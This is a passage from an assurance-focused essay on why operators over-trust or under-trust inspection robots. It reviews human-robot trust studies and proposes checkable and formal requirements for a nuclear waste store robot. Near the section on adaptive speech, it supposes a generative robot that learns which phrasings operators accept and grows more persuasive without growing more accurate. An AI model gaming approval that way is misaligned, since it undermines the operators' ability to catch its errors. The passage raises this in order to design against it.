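After a disagreement, the adults online did worse than chance. Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and participants were more reluctant to change an answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians.

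It's less clear that they were being unreasonable. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they could judge the robot only by its disagreements with them. If the robot's errors were independent of the student's, a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about four rounds out of twelve, with about a one in six chance of disagreeing in six or more. Six disagreements were therefore weak evidence that the robot was useless. People who thought the robot was better at the task than they were, as the adults online did on average, had some reason to defer to it. Their mistake was to assume it had an ability they had never seen it demonstrate.

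People also gave way mostly when they were unsure. Students who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who changed it. The students had to rely on their memory of a brief glimpse, whereas an operator can look at a photograph for as long as necessary. The share who give way is surely much lower than 58% for a wide crack in a clear picture, but it might not be for a faint line in a blurred picture of a wet weld.

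Even a much smaller share would matter. The earlier calculation for the waste store assumed that an operator who checks a report catches nine errors in ten. Suppose the operator opens every photograph and spots nine cracks in ten, but defers to the robot on one in five of the cracks spotted. The operator now misses 28% of the errors instead of 10%, and 2.8 wrong reports in every 1,000 get through, which exceeds the target of 2. A log of mouse clicks would not reveal the problem, because the operator did open every photograph.

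Making operators record their own judgement before they see the robot's may not be enough to stop them following a robot that is wrong. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a period of deliberation before the advice appears, but most of their participants changed their minds even though they had recorded an answer and a confidence rating before the robot gave its opinion. Judging first may help more when the operator can go back to the evidence.

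The robot's agreement also made participants who kept their answer about 16 percentage points more confident, although it was no evidence that they were right. An operator who misses a crack and then reads that the weld is sound will probably feel more confident and have less reason to look again.

### The Merced fire and shooting

The strongest evidence that people will follow a robot into danger comes from a virtual-reality study at the University of California, Merced. Nearly three in five participants followed the robot into danger after watching it get lost and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for the South Korean news site Insight, that the study, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, placed about 300 students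 in a virtual fire or shooting.

The set-up closely resembles an earlier one in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. In that version, a physical robot met each student in the laboratory and explained that they would tour possible new campus buildings and give their opinions. The student then put on a headset and sat in a swivel chair, with attachments on their shoes that let them walk through the virtual world. They started in a virtual copy of the laboratory. Hong reports that in the final study this copy included the red stapler on the desk.

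The 2023 study was designed to keep students from thinking that they had to follow the robot. In the first building, the robot reminded them that they could go anywhere and followed them while they explored for two minutes. It then told them they could leave by any exit they saw and asked them to lead the way out. It did not take a wrong turn until the second building, where it took two.

The emergency began after the robot had admitted its errors. In the fire, a device around the student's neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, the student heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and asked the student to follow. Overall, 59% of students followed it past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or the gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a less human-like one.

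When the robot shut down instead of giving directions, every student fled or hid. In the 2023 design, a separate group had this robot, which announced the emergency and said it would power down. If the finished study kept that design, the robot's guidance raised the share who went towards the danger from zero to 59%. This is much better evidence than the mock fire, because it shows what people do without a robot's directions. The students evidently understood that they were supposed to escape and could work out how.

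The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the guide being a robot. A loudspeaker or a human guide giving the same bad directions might have misled just as many students. The comparison also can't rule out obedience to the experiment. The researchers had supplied the robot, so some students may have thought it was leading them where the researchers wanted them to go. The free exploration and the choice of exits make this less likely, but a student could have known they were free to leave and still followed the robot to be polite.

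The difference between the two robots is large, but with about 100 students for each robot, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33 percentage points. The observed difference is also much larger than any between the several robot bodies tried in the drone experiments. The students in the laboratory responded with no detectable difference to a humanoid in the room and one on a screen. The adults online changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 69% with a box-like machine that talked in the same way, and 65% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts in a text box. These small differences seem to have come from the conversation rather than the face and arms.

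Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether a robot's features suit its task. A machine with cameras already looks suited to recognising images, so a face adds little, but a face and gestures might matter more for a social task. Leading a frightened person through a building may be closer to a social task, which would explain the larger gap at Merced, although nobody has tested this directly. If the explanation is right, the inspection robot's appearance probably matters less than the wording and responsiveness of its reports, because its job is to recognise cracks in images. A human-like manner can also reduce trust in a robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* that errors by an expressive humanoid made people more suspicious.

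The 59% at Merced is very close to the 60% of reports that the imaginary operator accepted unchecked, but the Merced figure is the share of people who followed a robot once. The calculation needs the share of reports that an operator accepts over months of work. A one-off test can't show whether everybody follows the robot some of the time or some people nearly always follow it and others never do. If operators differ that much, the risk at the waste store will depend heavily on who is on shift.

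### Why people follow

Researchers have proposed at least four reasons why people follow a robot that is wrong: stress, deference to authority, a sense that the robot has taken over responsibility, and a tendency to treat it as a well-meaning partner. These are worth trying to separate because they call for different remedies. A calmer control room might reduce stress, for example, but it would do little about an operator who thinks of the robot as the expert.

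Stress is the most obvious possible explanation. Wagner describes people in evacuations as tense, confused and inclined to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. Hong reports that the Merced researchers also argue that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider. This would fit the contrast between the mock fire and the maze, but none of these experiments compared how people made the same decision under stress and when calm. Stress may make the problem worse, but a quiet control room doesn't remove it, since most participants gave way in the drone task, which Holbrook and colleagues say was not particularly stressful.

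The Georgia Tech researchers thought that their robot might have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency. The explanation experiment is a weak test of this idea, because one message reminded people that the robot was an emergency robot. After that message 32% followed it, against 25% after the message that just called it a robot, a difference that could easily be chance. In the drone experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted the robot's competence, instead of or as well as deferring to it. But participants gave these ratings after the twelve rounds, so those who had often given way to the robot had a reason to decide that it was intelligent.

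There is less evidence about responsibility. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook says his team wants to understand when people feel they are no longer personally responsible because the robot is "in charge". The published results of these experiments don't include a measure of that feeling. The drone experiments do show that telling people the decision is theirs isn't enough, because the robot told every participant so at the start. A procedure which states that the operator is responsible for every accepted report may settle who gets the blame, but it is poor evidence that the operator will check the reports.

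The Merced study gives the most support to the idea that people treat the robot as a partner. The researchers suggest that danger strengthens people's urge to rely on others, and that this misleads them when they mistake a fallible machine for a well-meaning companion. The humanoid had more influence, and students who liked robots more were more likely to follow one into danger. Both findings fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that these students thought the robot was more capable. Separating the two would require comparing a likeable robot that seems incompetent with a capable one that nobody likes. Students' ratings could also help, since the 2023 design had them rate how likeable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed, both before the tour of the second building and just before the emergency.

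Until someone separates these causes, a safety case should not rely on removing only one of them. For example, choosing a plain machine with no face or voice is not enough to show that operators won't be swayed, because 49% of students at Merced followed the less human-like robot towards a fire or a gunman.

### Students and trained operators

The main objection to using any of this evidence in a safety case is that the participants were mostly students and people recruited online, not operators, and they had only just met the robot. In the evacuations, the robot was there to guide them, and they had no duty to check its work. An operator at a nuclear site has training, written procedures and time to think, sits well away from the danger, and can open the photographs.

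The second drone experiment partly answers this objection. Its participants were adults with an average age of 42, and they changed their answers more often than the students in the first experiment. The two groups did the task in different settings, so this doesn't show that older people are easier to sway, but youth and university life are clearly not the whole explanation. The drone participants also had a role much like an operator's, because they made their own assessment, received the robot's advice, and had the final say.

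Evidence about trained people is still needed. Holbrook and colleagues call for studies with military, police or emergency medical staff, and for tasks that resemble real ones more closely than the flashing photographs they used. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes a related project in which the psychologist Hansol Rheem is exploring how virtual reality and robotic teammates could prepare emergency responders for mass-casualty events. It would be particularly useful to know whether training makes people better at spotting the robot's errors, or only more confident in working with it.

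Training could plausibly help a good deal. An experienced inspector who knows what a crack looks like will be more certain than someone trying to recall a symbol, and in the drone experiments people who were more certain deferred to the robot less. But operators also have more reason to trust the robot than the Merced students did. The students had watched their robot get lost twice within minutes, while the operator in the waste store sees a robot that is right 99 times in 100. People paid to supervise can also become distracted, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash did.

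It would therefore be wrong for a safety case to use 59% or 67% as an estimate for trained operators, or to assume zero because they are trained. The shutdown group at Merced suggests a fairer way to find the number, which is to give operators the same photographs with and without the robot's report and count how many more cracks they miss when the robot wrongly reports that the weld is sound.

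## How trust and checking change during normal work

Giving operators the same photographs with and without the robot's reports would show how much the robot influences them at the time of the test. Its influence may be different two years and several thousand reports later, when the operators are used to a robot that is nearly always right and have formed opinions of it that may have little to do with how well it judges welds.

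### A long run of correct reports

People tend to check less while nothing goes wrong. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day they chose between a trip into the jungle, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could find out whether the cat had eaten. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so it died if a participant went on jungle trips throughout the failure.

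| | Average trust in the robot (0 to 10) | Average number of checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, with three failures | 3.4 | 2.6 |

In the end, 58% of the cats died. Participants who owned a pet in real life did not do reliably better than the rest.

The last week of the experiment is weak evidence that people go on relying on a robot they have stopped trusting. Trust fell by more than half that week while checks barely rose, but the count of checks includes days before the failure, and people who went on jungle trips instead of checking couldn't know that anything was wrong. The experiment is better evidence for the decline in checking over the first three weeks, although Ullrich and colleagues had deliberately made checking boring and the alternative fun. Control room operators rarely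 have such a fun alternative, but wanting to go home on time may also tempt them to skip checks.

Warnings at the start made little lasting difference. Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the feeder failing, and others watched it working. Trust started at 3.5 in the first group and 6.5 in the second, but after a week of faultless feeding it had risen to 6.8 and 7.6. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they checked or how many cats they lost. Showing new operators a video of the robot misjudging a weld would probably not make them cautious for long either.

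Skipping checks also hides the evidence that might persuade an operator to start checking again. Suppose the inspection robot sends 40 reports a shift, 1 in 100 reports is wrong, and an operator who opens the photograph with a report spots nine errors in ten. An operator who opens every photograph will notice an error about every three shifts. One who opens 40% of them will notice one about every seven shifts, and one who opens 10%, about every 28. The robot is equally accurate in all three cases, but to the operator who checks least it seems to make a tenth as many errors as it does to the one who checks everything, unless they count errors per photograph opened instead of per report received.

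Some of the decline in checking is reasonable, because an operator who has checked hundreds of reports and found very few errors has learnt that the robot is usually right. But the safety case relies on the robot's accuracy, in the 1 in 100 figure, and then assumes that the operator will keep checking as if the robot were much less accurate.

### Pilots, doctors and missile crews

Trained people show similar habits. Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) brings together evidence from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. It distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice despite other evidence. At the waste store, an operator would make an error of omission by failing to notice that the robot had skipped a container, and an error of commission by accepting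 its report that a visibly cracked weld is sound.

Pilots have made errors of commission in realistic cockpit simulators. In research by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), pilots who had said that a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine did shut one down when the alert came. This should worry anyone whose evidence includes interviews with operators, because people who sincerely say they would always open the photograph may not do so.

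Stein also cites research in which more automation improved pilots' flying and reduced their mental workload, but they paid less attention to their main instruments. A site that monitors only overall results would therefore record an improvement while the human safeguard weakened.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients from written cases, sometimes with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, the clinicians would do better without the model only if it were biased in more than a fifth of cases. An aid that is wrong one time in a hundred could easily be worth having. But the safety case must also cover how people perform when the aid is wrong, which can't be determined from average accuracy.

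Stein cites other studies that look at this directly. When Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave trainee doctors deliberately wrong computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several studies of decision aids, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. These rates aren't comparable to the 58% of students who gave way in the drone experiment, because the drone figure counts only the rounds in which the robot disagreed.

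Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 2003, American crews operating the Patriot missile system in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. Hawley (2017) blamed unwarranted trust in the classifications, and traced it to training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. The crews' training had not put enough emphasis on checking the classifications independently.

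### An organisation that stops checking

Stein uses these cases to argue more broadly that automation bias is a reliability problem of people and organisations, and that engineers should treat it as a separate hazard instead of hoping that a more accurate model will fix it. His paper is about AI software that helps nuclear engineers and regulators review safety documents by summarising them, checking them against the rules or flagging anomalies. The paper is relevant to the waste store because the operator may stop checking the robot, and an inspector who uses such software may stop checking the robot's safety case.

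Document review is slow, which gives reviewers time to think. Several people also look at the same case, and they have to write down their reasons. But Stein thinks slow work also has dangers, because people get used to the software over months, lose the skills they no longer practise, and assume a colleague has done the checking. He cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

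In the earlier example, adding a second operator, an obvious remedy when the first misses too many errors, would not meet the target. One operator who accepts 60% of reports unchecked lets 64% of the errors through. Two such operators working independently would let through 41%, or 4.1 wrong reports in every 1,000, still twice the target. They would not be independent, because the same robot influences both. If they tended to skip the same reports, the second would catch very few of the errors the first missed.

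Loss of skill makes the damage harder to undo. Suppose the operator, after a year of rarely looking at welds, misses three cracks in ten instead of one. If a manager then notices the unopened photographs and orders everyone to open all of them, 3 errors in every 1,000 reports will still go undetected, compared with a target of 2.

Stein recommends five controls:

- a qualified person forms a judgement on safety-significant findings before seeing the software's;
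- the software shows its uncertainty, assumptions and limits prominently;
- every finding links to the evidence behind it;
- staff regularly do some of the work without the software;
- named people take responsibility for each judgement, and the organisation tracks how often they accept, change or dispute the software's findings and whether they catch errors that someone has planted.

The last two would probably help the waste store most, because they deal with what happens after the first few months. Stein points out that how well operators check a system when it enters service may not predict how well they check it two years later. Regular practice without the robot would maintain their skill at spotting errors. Planted errors would show whether they were still checking, and might also keep them checking, since operators would encounter mistakes more often than the robot makes them. In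 aviation, training with deliberate automation failures has reduced automation bias more than warnings alone have, but it has not eliminated it.

Naming a responsible person is less certain to work. Skitka and colleagues found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, and that following procedure gave less protection. Filling in a signature box is following a procedure, and the drone experiment showed that telling people a decision is theirs isn't enough.

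Stein acknowledges the lack of direct evidence from nuclear review, where few organisations yet use such software on a large scale. He argues by analogy with medicine and aviation, and does not estimate how much the five controls would reduce the risk. He makes a convincing argument for measuring the hazard, but a safety case could not take credit for the controls on this evidence.

### When the operator sees an error

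The cat experiment suggests that a few visible failures can undo weeks of growing trust. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what happens after such failures and found that people grow suspicious of an expressive humanoid that makes errors.

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes a study in which fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden person controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded. For the others, it said the same things without moving. Each man chose the most useful of three items for a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could then change his mind. Pepper argued sensibly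 in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic.

In that round, Pepper's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and they reported much less trust in both versions of the robot. The researchers also measured activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in regions that people use to reason about other minds. Oxytocin also rose, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less and took less of its advice. The researchers think the hormone was a sign of vigilance rather than affection.

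Drexel University presents this as evidence that charm makes mistakes more damaging, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that mistakes do damage in general. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded. The chain from brain activity to oxytocin, distrust and ignored advice comes from exploratory analyses, with only about 25 men in each group. The errors also came in the last round of a long session, when some of the men may simply have been tired of Pepper. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses allowing for the order of the rounds gave the hormone pattern only small support.

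For the waste store, the kind of error matters more than the hormones. Pepper's errors were rude and obvious, unlike a wrong report about a weld. An operator might well become wary of a robot that garbles its messages but judges welds correctly, and stay comfortable with a fluent one that misses cracks. Either reaction would make the operator's trust less well calibrated. A real robot's errors are also unscripted. Heron and Lau (2026) note in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers rarely examine how people come to trust a robot acting fully on its own.

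### How trust comes back

There is less evidence about how trust recovers than about how it is lost. The Drexel sessions ended with the errors, so they can't show whether a fourth, sensible round would have restored Pepper's influence. In the cat experiment, the people who had watched the feeder fail on video regained most of their trust within a week of good service. But watching a failure on video is much milder than losing a cat because a machine failed, or finding that a container you passed as sound is leaking.

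Expectations seem to affect how far trust falls after a robot fails. Some participants in the cat experiment had read enthusiastic reviews of the feeder and others had read complaints. The difference in their trust disappeared once they had used the robot, but after the failures, the people who had read the good reviews trusted it less (3.0 versus 3.9). If a supplier oversells an inspection robot, operators may trust it too little after its first obvious mistake.

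Designers can also have the robot apologise. Most of the students at Merced still followed the robot after it admitted its wrong turns. Finding out whether the admission encouraged them would take a comparison group whose robot got lost and said nothing about it.

An assurance engineer also shouldn't necessarily want an apology to restore the operator's trust. If the robot misjudged a wet weld because of reflections, and still can't see through them, an apology that restores trust does harm. It would be more useful for the robot to give the cause of the error and list its earlier reports on wet welds so that the operator can recheck them. That might restore trust more slowly, but the operator would have grounds for it.

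### Mine rescuers who don't trust robots

Some operators distrust robots from the start. Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues interviewed ten mine rescue specialists for *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026), seven of whom had worked in a real emergency. The specialists wanted a robot that could map a damaged mine and measure its gases before anyone went in, but several doubted that they would get one. "We've never been successful with a robot yet," said one. Another would not accept a system that failed even one per cent of the time, which is the error rate of the imaginary inspection robot.

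Robots have run into problems in several mine rescues. At the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006, a rescue robot's tether became tangled and the robot lost power within the first 40 feet. At Crandall Canyon in Utah in 2007, dust interfered with a robot's sensors and the ground was unstable. Rescuers at Beaconsfield in Australia could not use their robot because the tunnels were too cramped and irregular.

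With a record like that, distrust may be justified. It becomes undertrust when people carry it over to a better machine. Undertrust can put people at serious risk. If rescuers won't believe a robot's gas readings, somebody has to go in and take them. At the waste store, an operator who had worked with a poor robot might needlessly expose people to radiation by sending them to inspect containers by hand.

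The rescuers said that a robot could earn their trust through trials and successful missions. One went further and said, "you don't need to verify it - once it has a history". Undertrust can turn into overtrust this way, without ever settling at a level that matches the robot's reliability. Success in dry tunnels is weak evidence that a robot will work in flooded ones, and an operator who has stopped verifying will be slow to notice if it doesn't.

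Most of the interviewees' requests would suit the waste store. The interviewees wanted to keep control of the robot, and one summed up its role as "data—yes, decision-making—no". On that principle, the inspection robot would show the photograph first and give its verdict afterwards, if at all. Bakzadeh and colleagues recommend that the display include the robot's confidence, a log of its errors and a manual override. They haven't yet built or tested such a display. The pilots' experience shows that what rescuers say about trust in an interview may not match what they do underground.

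### Confidence, explanations and adaptive speech

A robot's stated confidence is meant to direct the operator's attention to the doubtful reports. This can work, but only if the robot's errors are heavily concentrated in its low-confidence reports. Suppose the robot makes 10 errors per 1,000 reports, and the operator checks the 40% of reports with the lowest confidence and catches nine in ten of the errors there. To meet the target of 2 undetected errors per 1,000 reports, almost 90% of the robot's errors must fall within that 40%. If only 70% do, 3.7 errors per 1,000 reports go undetected.

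Operators will also compare the robot's verdict with what they can see. *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 118 students who patrolled a virtual town with a robot. In each of 24 scenes, the students looked for signs of danger such as broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people. The robot then judged the scene safe or threatening in a text message and gave a reason. The students rated their confidence in its judgement and their willingness to act on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust averaged about 4 when the robot's verdict matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it didn't.

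Lin and colleagues regard this as broadly rational, since the look of a place is evidence about whether it is dangerous. This is partly reassuring for the waste store, because the operator should become suspicious if the robot reports the weld as sound when it has an obvious crack. But a robot is most useful when it detects something that people can't see, and people trusted it least in those cases. If a hairline crack is invisible at a glance and the robot also misses it, both will be wrong, but the operator's trust will be at its highest because they agree.

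The students never learned whether the robot was right, so the experiment doesn't show how these judgements would change with experience, but it does show that the robot's stated reasons can affect people differently. For half the students, the robot based its verdicts on physical readings, such as traces of chemicals, and for the other half it inferred people's emotions and intentions. Average trust was about the same in both groups. But a student's general willingness to rely on robots predicted trust in the robot that inferred emotions (a correlation of 0.44) and hardly predicted trust in the robot that used physical readings (0.07). Changing how a robot words its reasons might leave operators' average trust unchanged while making some too trusting and others too suspicious.

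Explanations have not protected people well against bad advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 points lower with a biased AI model than without any help, and still 9.1 points lower when the model explained its diagnoses. The difference between the two could have been chance. Together with the evacuation robot that attracted followers by giving a false reason, this suggests that operators can't be relied on to recognize a bad explanation. Stein's proposal to link findings to evidence is more promising because it shows people where to look. For example, a box drawn around the least certain stretch of an edge invites operators to check it, rather than simply agree with an explanation such as "Sound, because its edge is unbroken." Somebody would still have to test whether operators look inside the box and whether they stop looking outside it.

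A further difficulty is that designers can't fully predict what a robot will say when it composes its own sentences with generative AI. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) stresses that they can only steer it, for example through its training data, its instructions and the information it can reach. The paper proposes that the information such a system has about itself, its user and the situation shapes how it tries to persuade, which in turn shapes how the user responds. The paper cites evidence that messages are more persuasive when a language model tailors them to the reader's personality or politics.

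A trial with one set of messages gives an assessor less evidence about a robot that composes its own messages than about one with fixed phrases, because the robot may write something different next month or write differently to each operator. Vonschallen and colleagues draw on older theories of persuasion, which hold that people who lack the time or motivation to weigh an argument rely more on superficial cues, such as the number of arguments. An operator with forty reports to clear before going home is in that position. The safest course for the waste store is probably to use fixed wording for verdicts on welds and to keep the robot from learning which phrases each operator accepts. A system that treated accepted reports as successes could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

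### Should the robot be engaging?

Much of this evidence seems to favour a dull robot, but there is also a case against one. In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* (2019), Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian tested whether people are more likely to heed safety warnings from a robot with good manners.

Thirty people solved Sudoku puzzles in a house near the University of Hertfordshire while a robot patrolled the rooms. It interrupted them four times, once about an oven that was on, twice about power plugs and once about another robot that was overheating. For half the participants, the patrolling robot kept a normal distance, approached from the front and began with "Excuse me?" For the rest, it passed too close, came up from behind with its head down and began with "Hey!" The warnings were the same for both groups. The experimenters had told all the participants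 that they could choose whether to respond.

People tended to respond more to the polite robot. The gap was clearest at the second warning about plugs, when fewer people responded than at the first. Those who got up for the polite robot almost always dealt with the hazard, whereas some of those who got up for the rude one then decided not to. Holthaus and colleagues call this an indicative trend because the study was too small to establish a difference. Participants also rated the polite robot only slightly more likeable (4.0 against 3.6 out of 5), so it's not certain that social credibility was the cause, and a warning from behind may just be easier to ignore.

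If the Hertfordshire trend is real, it is consistent with the result from Merced, where more students followed a humanoid into danger than followed a less human-like robot, and those who liked robots were more likely to follow. Both would be expected if people are more inclined to do what an engaging robot tells them. But people might draw conflicting design recommendations from the two results, because the warnings in Hertfordshire were true and the directions at Merced were false.

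How serious that conflict is depends on whether engagement makes people pay attention to a message, so that they check it themselves, or believe it, so that they don't bother. More attention would help whether the robot was right or wrong, but more belief would help only with true messages and would do harm with false ones. The Hertfordshire study recorded getting up separately from dealing with the hazard, which helps separate the two effects, but it included no false warnings. At Merced, nobody had a photograph to open to check the message.

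An experiment could separate the two by giving trained operators the same inspection job with an engaging robot and a curt one. Each robot would send true and false alarms, and true and false reports that a weld is sound. The experimenters would record both whether the operator opened the photograph and what the operator decided. If the engaging robot led people to open more photographs and catch more of its errors, there would be no conflict. If it led them to act on more true alarms but also to accept more false reports without opening the photograph, the conflict would be real. The experiment should last for weeks, because first impressions faded quickly in the cat study and because an engaging robot might lose more trust than a curt one after its first visible error.

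If the conflict is real, the safety case has to weigh one harm against the other. For example, an engaging manner might raise the share of genuine alarms that the operator acts on from 70% to 90%, but also raise the share of reports accepted unchecked from 30% to 60%. With one genuine alarm for every 1,000 reports, the site would miss 0.2 fewer alarms per 1,000 reports and let through 2.7 more wrong reports. The engaging robot would be safer only if a missed alarm did more than 13 times as much harm as an undetected wrong report. That could be true of an alarm that keeps people out of a contaminated building. For a home robot that mostly gives warnings and seldom tells anyone that all is well, the balance would favour an engaging manner much more.

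The inspection robot could perhaps combine considerate, attention-getting alarms with plain reports. This assumes that operators can take the alarms seriously without also trusting the reports more. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people often form one overall level of trust in a machine and apply it to everything the machine does. If so, considerate alarms would make the reports more persuasive too.

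## Writing requirements that can be checked

A designer who wants operators to heed the robot's alarms without accepting its reports unchecked must first write that down as something a test could show to be false. "The robot must not mislead its operator" is too vague. Two engineers could argue all afternoon about whether a robot that pauses beside a weld because the network is slow has misled anyone. A checkable requirement can limit the robot's conduct, guarantee the operator the means to check, or limit how often wrong reports get through. The waste store could have one of each:

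- **Conduct.** The display never shows a radiation reading without the range in which the true value probably lies.
- **Opportunity.** Before accepting or rejecting a report, the operator has at least 60 seconds free of other tasks, and can open a photograph from a camera that the robot did not use for its verdict.
- **Outcome.** Operators accept no more than 20% of the robot's wrong reports about welds, and overrule no more than 2% of its correct ones.

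The 20% follows from the site's target, which allows 2 undetected errors for every 10 that the robot makes. The other figures are illustrative.

### What each requirement leaves uncovered

The conduct requirement concerns only the robot, so engineers can check it without recruiting any operators. It is also simple enough to write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

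$$\Box\,(\mathit{reading} \rightarrow \mathit{range})$$

Here *reading* is true whenever the display shows a radiation reading, and *range* is true whenever the display shows the range beside that reading. The arrow means "if the first, then the second", and the box means "now and at every later moment". If the display shows several readings at once, each needs its own copy of the formula.

One screenshot of a bare number would prove the requirement false. But a blank screen satisfies it, because the formula demands nothing when there is no reading. To rule out a silent robot, the engineers need a second formula:

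$$\Box\,(\mathit{arrive} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{report})$$

The diamond means "now or at some later moment", so the formula requires that whenever the robot arrives at a container, it eventually sends a report. The report could come ten years later, so no finite log could prove such a formula false. In practice the engineers would add a deadline, such as five minutes.

Both formulas can hold while the robot misleads its operator, for example by stating ranges that are far too narrow. Engineers could add a requirement that the true value lies inside the stated range for at least 95% of readings, and test it with radioactive sources of known strength. They still wouldn't know whether the range makes operators check more or less.

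The opportunity requirement is about the operator's situation, and a site can often check it with arithmetic. If forty reports arrive ten minutes before the end of a shift, the operator has 15 seconds for each instead of the required 60, so the site fails the requirement. The 60-second figure should come from a trial that measures how long inspectors need to find nine cracks in ten. The separate camera guards against a dirty lens. These measures don't ensure that operators look. Participants in the cat experiment could check on the robot every day, but they mostly did not check.

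The outcome requirement covers that gap, along with causes nobody anticipated, such as the robot's pauses. It also limits how often the operator may overrule correct reports, because an operator who rejected every report would never accept a wrong one but would keep sending repair crews to undamaged containers.

The site also has to set a pass mark that decides whether the outcome requirement is met. If the site plants 100 wrong reports among the real ones, operators who accept 20% of wrong reports would accept 13 or fewer of the planted ones only about 5% of the time. A pass mark of 13 therefore gives reasonable assurance that the true rate is below 20%, and a group that accepts 10% would pass about seven times in eight. These figures treat each planted report as an independent trial, which is optimistic if a few operators account for most of the acceptances. The site should probably set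 a limit for each operator too, because ten operators who accept 12% on average could include one who accepts 60%.

A failed trial shows that too many errors got through, but not whether the cause was the wording, the queue or the operators' training. It also comes after the robot has been built. Conduct and opportunity requirements give designers something to build to from the start. They amount to a prediction that operators will catch enough errors if the robot and the site meet them, and only evidence about outcomes can show whether that prediction is right.

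### The case for formal requirements

Researchers have often measured how well people and robots work together, but they have seldom defined what counts as correct interaction. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers should define it, using a formal language where possible.

One reason Kress-Gazit and colleagues give is that engineers could then use the methods that already give guarantees about aircraft control systems. They describe four, starting with the most exhaustive. Synthesis generates a system automatically from its specification. Formal verification, which includes model checking, either shows that every possible behaviour of a model meets the specification or produces a counterexample. Runtime monitoring checks the real system as it operates. Testing, often in simulation, can handle the most complex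 and realistic systems but guarantees nothing. They think engineers need a combination. The rule about radiation readings would rely mainly on a monitor, which could hide any number that arrives without a range.

Their other reason is that anyone building a formal model has to state what they assume about the operator. Engineers often use assume-guarantee reasoning, which means proving that a system behaves correctly if its inputs meet some condition. For the waste store, the guarantee might be that no more than 2 wrong reports in 1,000 go undetected, provided that the operator properly checks every report with a confidence figure below 90%. I would go further than they do and say that the condition is more useful than the proof, because an assessor can now ask what evidence supports it.

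Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system, and they found very few formal specifications of human-robot interaction. Physical quantities such as position and speed often aren't enough to express what matters. A rehabilitation robot, for example, has to keep a patient upright without doing so much of the work that the exercise loses its value. Similarly, a model of the waste store that tracks only the robot and the containers can't represent the operator's belief that a weld is sound.

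Operators also change over time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that they become less cautious as they get used to a machine, and that changes can occur over a day, through fatigue, or over months. If the operator starts skipping low-confidence reports in the sixth month, the proof is still valid, but its proviso is false, so the guarantee no longer holds. They call for monitors that could detect such changes during use. A log of opened photographs would be a crude monitor, though it would miss an operator who opens them without looking.

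There is no typical operator to model. A simple model may be enough for some purposes, as in driver-assistance systems that suggest a break when a driver's eyes stop moving. It would probably not be enough to predict which operators will defer to the robot about a faint line in a blurred photograph.

In discussing trust, they argue that a robot must seem safe as well as be safe, which may require a generous safety margin. That makes sense for someone carrying a heavy load with a robot, but a remote operator whose job is to catch errors may miss them if the robot seems safer than it is.

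### Verifying trust itself

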